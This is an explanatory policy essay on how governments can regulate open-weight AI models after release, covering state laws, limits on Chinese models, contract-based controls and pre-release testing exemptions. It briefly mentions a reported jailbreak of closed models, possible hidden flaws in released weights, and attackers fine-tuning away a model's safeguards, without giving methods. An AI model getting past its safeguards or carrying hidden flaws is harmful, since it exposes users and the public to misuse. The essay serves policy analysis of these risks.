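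The government has used stronger powers against closed models. In June, after a reported jailbreak (a way of getting past a model's safeguards), the Commerce Department issued an order about Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5, and Anthropic took both models offline for more than two weeks, according to *White House to host meeting on new AI review regime* (2026). A similar order to Meta about Muse Spark Open would stop little beyond new downloads from Meta's own page.

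### State laws on large developers

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, applies to developers of models trained with more than 10^26 operations, ten times the EU's threshold. Developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue have the most duties. They must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks and report critical safety incidents within 15 days.

SB 53 has no exemption for open weights. It defines deploying a model as making it available to others for use, modification or copying, which includes publishing the files. A covered developer therefore has to publish a transparency report by the time it uploads the weights, whether it uses the MIT licence or its own terms. An ordinary company that fine-tunes the model isn't covered, because it hasn't itself used enough computing power to qualify.

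New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 take effect at the start of 2027 and also target large frontier developers. The Paypers reported in November that New York will require incident reports within 72 hours and can fine a developer up to $1 million for a first violation. Morrison Foerster wrote in July that Illinois will be the first state to require annual independent audits, starting in 2028. The conditions these sources describe concern the developer's size and models, not the licence.

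For open-weight models, the high computing threshold matters more than the lack of an exemption. Kimi K3 would need about 160 trillion training tokens to reach 10^26 operations, and Muse Spark Open would need nearly 400 trillion. Reinforcement learning would add to the total computation, but both models could easily be below the threshold. Meta may still have duties because of larger models it has trained.

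Incident reports also give a state less information about open-weight models. Chae and colleagues note that open-weight developers often have no practical way to monitor or remedy what others do with their models. A developer that never hears about an attack can't report it, even if the law sets a 72-hour deadline.

### Limits on Chinese models

The US debate about Chinese models is mostly about who made them. In July, a White House official accused Moonshot of covertly copying Anthropic's most advanced model to build Kimi K3 (Digital Journal, *White House accuses China's Moonshot of stealing Anthropic AI*, 2026). By late August, the White House was considering a ban on Chinese open models, despite objections from Nvidia and other technology companies (Hess, *US still pinning down AI approach*, 2026). It had not adopted one by early December.

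On 20 November, the Republican chairs of two House committees made a narrower proposal. According to The Record, their report recommends barring Chinese open-weight models from federal contract work and sensitive infrastructure, and building up American alternatives. It names Airbnb, DoorDash and the maker of Cursor among the companies that use Chinese models, and warns that removing the models later would take years.

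A procurement rule is much easier to enforce than a general ban, because the government can ask contractors to state which models they use and cancel a contract if the answer is false, without having to find every copy of the weights. People with private copies could ignore a general ban, just as they could ignore a use restriction in a licence.

Contractors may find that question hard to answer. Cursor's announcement of Composer 2 didn't mention Kimi, and most models on Hugging Face don't name a base model. A rule would have to specify whether it covered American models fine-tuned from Chinese weights, and how much retraining, if any, would exempt a model.

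The security case for a ban is also weaker when an American company runs the model on its own servers, because the model doesn't have to send any data to China. Hidden flaws in the weights and dependence on a foreign developer for new versions remain possible dangers, but they justify keeping an untested model out of a power station more than they justify keeping it off a travel website.

American alternatives would make any of these limits less burdensome, but the administration has given them little attention in its formal plans. *The US critical tech list has crypto, not open-weight AI* (Stan, 2026) reports that the White House's August technology strategy names 15 critical areas and never mentions open weights, though a separate AI plan was still to come.

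### Why a contract makes a model easier to restrict

Custom licence terms can give a government more control over a model than a permissive licence does. A US host can download an MIT-licensed model, run it and sell access without dealing with its Chinese developer, but a large host that wants to sell access to Kimi K3 has to sign a contract with Moonshot.

According to Interconnected, Peter Harrell, a former Biden administration official who specialises in export and transaction controls, doubts that courts would let the government prohibit the use of freely downloaded weights. Courts might treat the download as a transfer of "information", which is exempt from some controls, rather than a service or business transaction.

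A contract would give the government two clearer options. The Commerce Department can block certain technology transactions with companies from "foreign adversary" countries under the ICTS rule, although it has rarely used this power. The government could also put Moonshot on a sanctions list, which would make it illegal for Americans to do business with the company, including paying it a share of revenue.

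The government might reply that it doesn't need a contract, because the ICTS rule's definition of a transaction also includes using or installing a technology. But a regulation can't go further than the law behind it, and that law has an exemption for information. A court would have to decide whether model weights are more like a book or a piece of equipment.

Restricting contracts could also push hosts towards permissively licensed Chinese models. If sanctions made K3 unavailable, a US host could switch to GLM-5.1 the same day, because the MIT licence doesn't require an agreement with Z.ai. The government would have cut off Moonshot's revenue without much reducing American use of Chinese AI. Seeing this, other developers would have one more reason to release their models under the MIT licence.

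### Who can still be regulated after release

Publishing weights spreads control over several parties. Regulators can still reach most of them, but each can do different things.

| Party | What it still controls | What a regulator could require |
|---|---|---|
| Developer | The official download page, documentation and future models | Tests before the next release, updated documentation, warnings and incident reports |
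| Hosting platform | The copies on its own site | Remove a file, or refuse uploads that don't name their licence and base model |
| Company that modifies the model | Its own version | Document the changes and repeat the safety tests |
| Inference provider | The running service, accounts and logs | Check customers' identities, look for misuse, close accounts or stop offering the model |
| Company deploying the model | Which model it uses, and what that model can access | Keep a record of models, test the product and replace a faulty model |
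| End user | A private copy | Obey the law on hacking, fraud and other crimes |

If researchers find a hidden flaw in a popular open-weight coding model, the developer can publish a warning and a corrected model. Hugging Face can take down the old files or put a notice on the model's page, and inference providers can switch all their customers to the new version within hours. Companies running private copies have to hear about the problem and replace the files themselves.

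Inference providers have the most control, because they are the only party on this list that can routinely see other people's prompts and block them. Their control matters most for very large models such as Kimi K3, which few people can afford to run privately. A 27-billion-parameter model fits on a workstation, so people trying to avoid oversight could run it themselves, and a rule for inference providers would mostly affect everyone else.

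The AI Act puts its main duties on a model's provider. Under the Commission's guidelines, the provider is the developer who uploads the model, not the website that stores the files. The same reasoning suggests that a company selling access to unmodified weights isn't normally the provider either. This protects small hosts from having to document models they didn't train, but it also means that a company selling access has fewer duties than the developer, even though the company could spot misuse and the developer can't.

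Rules for inference providers would have drawbacks. Monitoring means examining prompts that may contain confidential code, and identity checks would be a burden on students and small companies. A regulator could limit both requirements to the few models with strong hacking abilities. Some customers would move to foreign hosts, so the rules would work better if several countries adopted them.

Companies that deploy these models are easier to regulate because they have names, addresses and customers. A bank regulator can require banks to test coding agents and restrict the agents' access to live systems, whether the model is open or closed. Such rules reduce accidents and insecure code but don't affect attackers.

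### Should open-weight models be exempt from testing?

Supporters of an exemption can argue that testing takes time and money that small developers don't have. A university that had to arrange government tests for every new model might stop publishing them. Delays could also help Chinese competitors. If American developers waited 30 days for a review while Moonshot and Z.ai released models freely, companies would build on the Chinese models and the tests would prevent very little harm.

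Most new open-weight models also add little to what attackers can already download, so testing them before release wouldn't reduce the risk by much. Once the weights are public, anyone can study the model, which isn't true of a closed model.

The reported US framework requests testing only for models that a developer can still withdraw. The main objection is that testing before release is most valuable when the release can't be undone. Anthropic could take Fable 5 offline after a reported jailbreak and bring it back later, but Meta couldn't do that with Muse Spark Open. If independent researchers found a dangerous ability a week after the weights came out, attackers would already have had the model for that week.

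The argument that open-weight models are too weak to need testing is also harder to defend now that Kimi K3.1 Pro has matched Claude Mythos 5 in UK hacking tests. K3.1 Pro is Chinese, so a voluntary American scheme wouldn't have covered it even without the US exemption. But an American open-weight model of the same strength would apparently be exempt, even though concern about an earlier Mythos model led to the executive order.

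Reviewing open-weight models only after their abilities jump, as Xinhua describes, can be too late to affect their release. Someone has to test a model to know that its abilities have jumped, and the weights may already be public by then.

A better rule would exempt models based on their ability, regardless of their licence or whether their weights are public. The developer could run a short set of standard tests and compare the results with those of the strongest model that people can already download. If the new model was clearly weaker, the developer could release it without further review. The developer would also have to test a fine-tuned version, because attackers won't keep the original's safeguards.

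This needn't delay releases much. Moonshot offered K3.1 Pro through its own service for 13 days before it published the weights, and UK and US testers examined K3 during a similar gap in July. Governments could routinely ask for that interval for the few most capable models. However, 13 days is less than half of the 30 days in the executive order. Testers who found a serious problem would also need the developer's agreement to stop the weights from being published, or a legal power that the US order doesn't provide.
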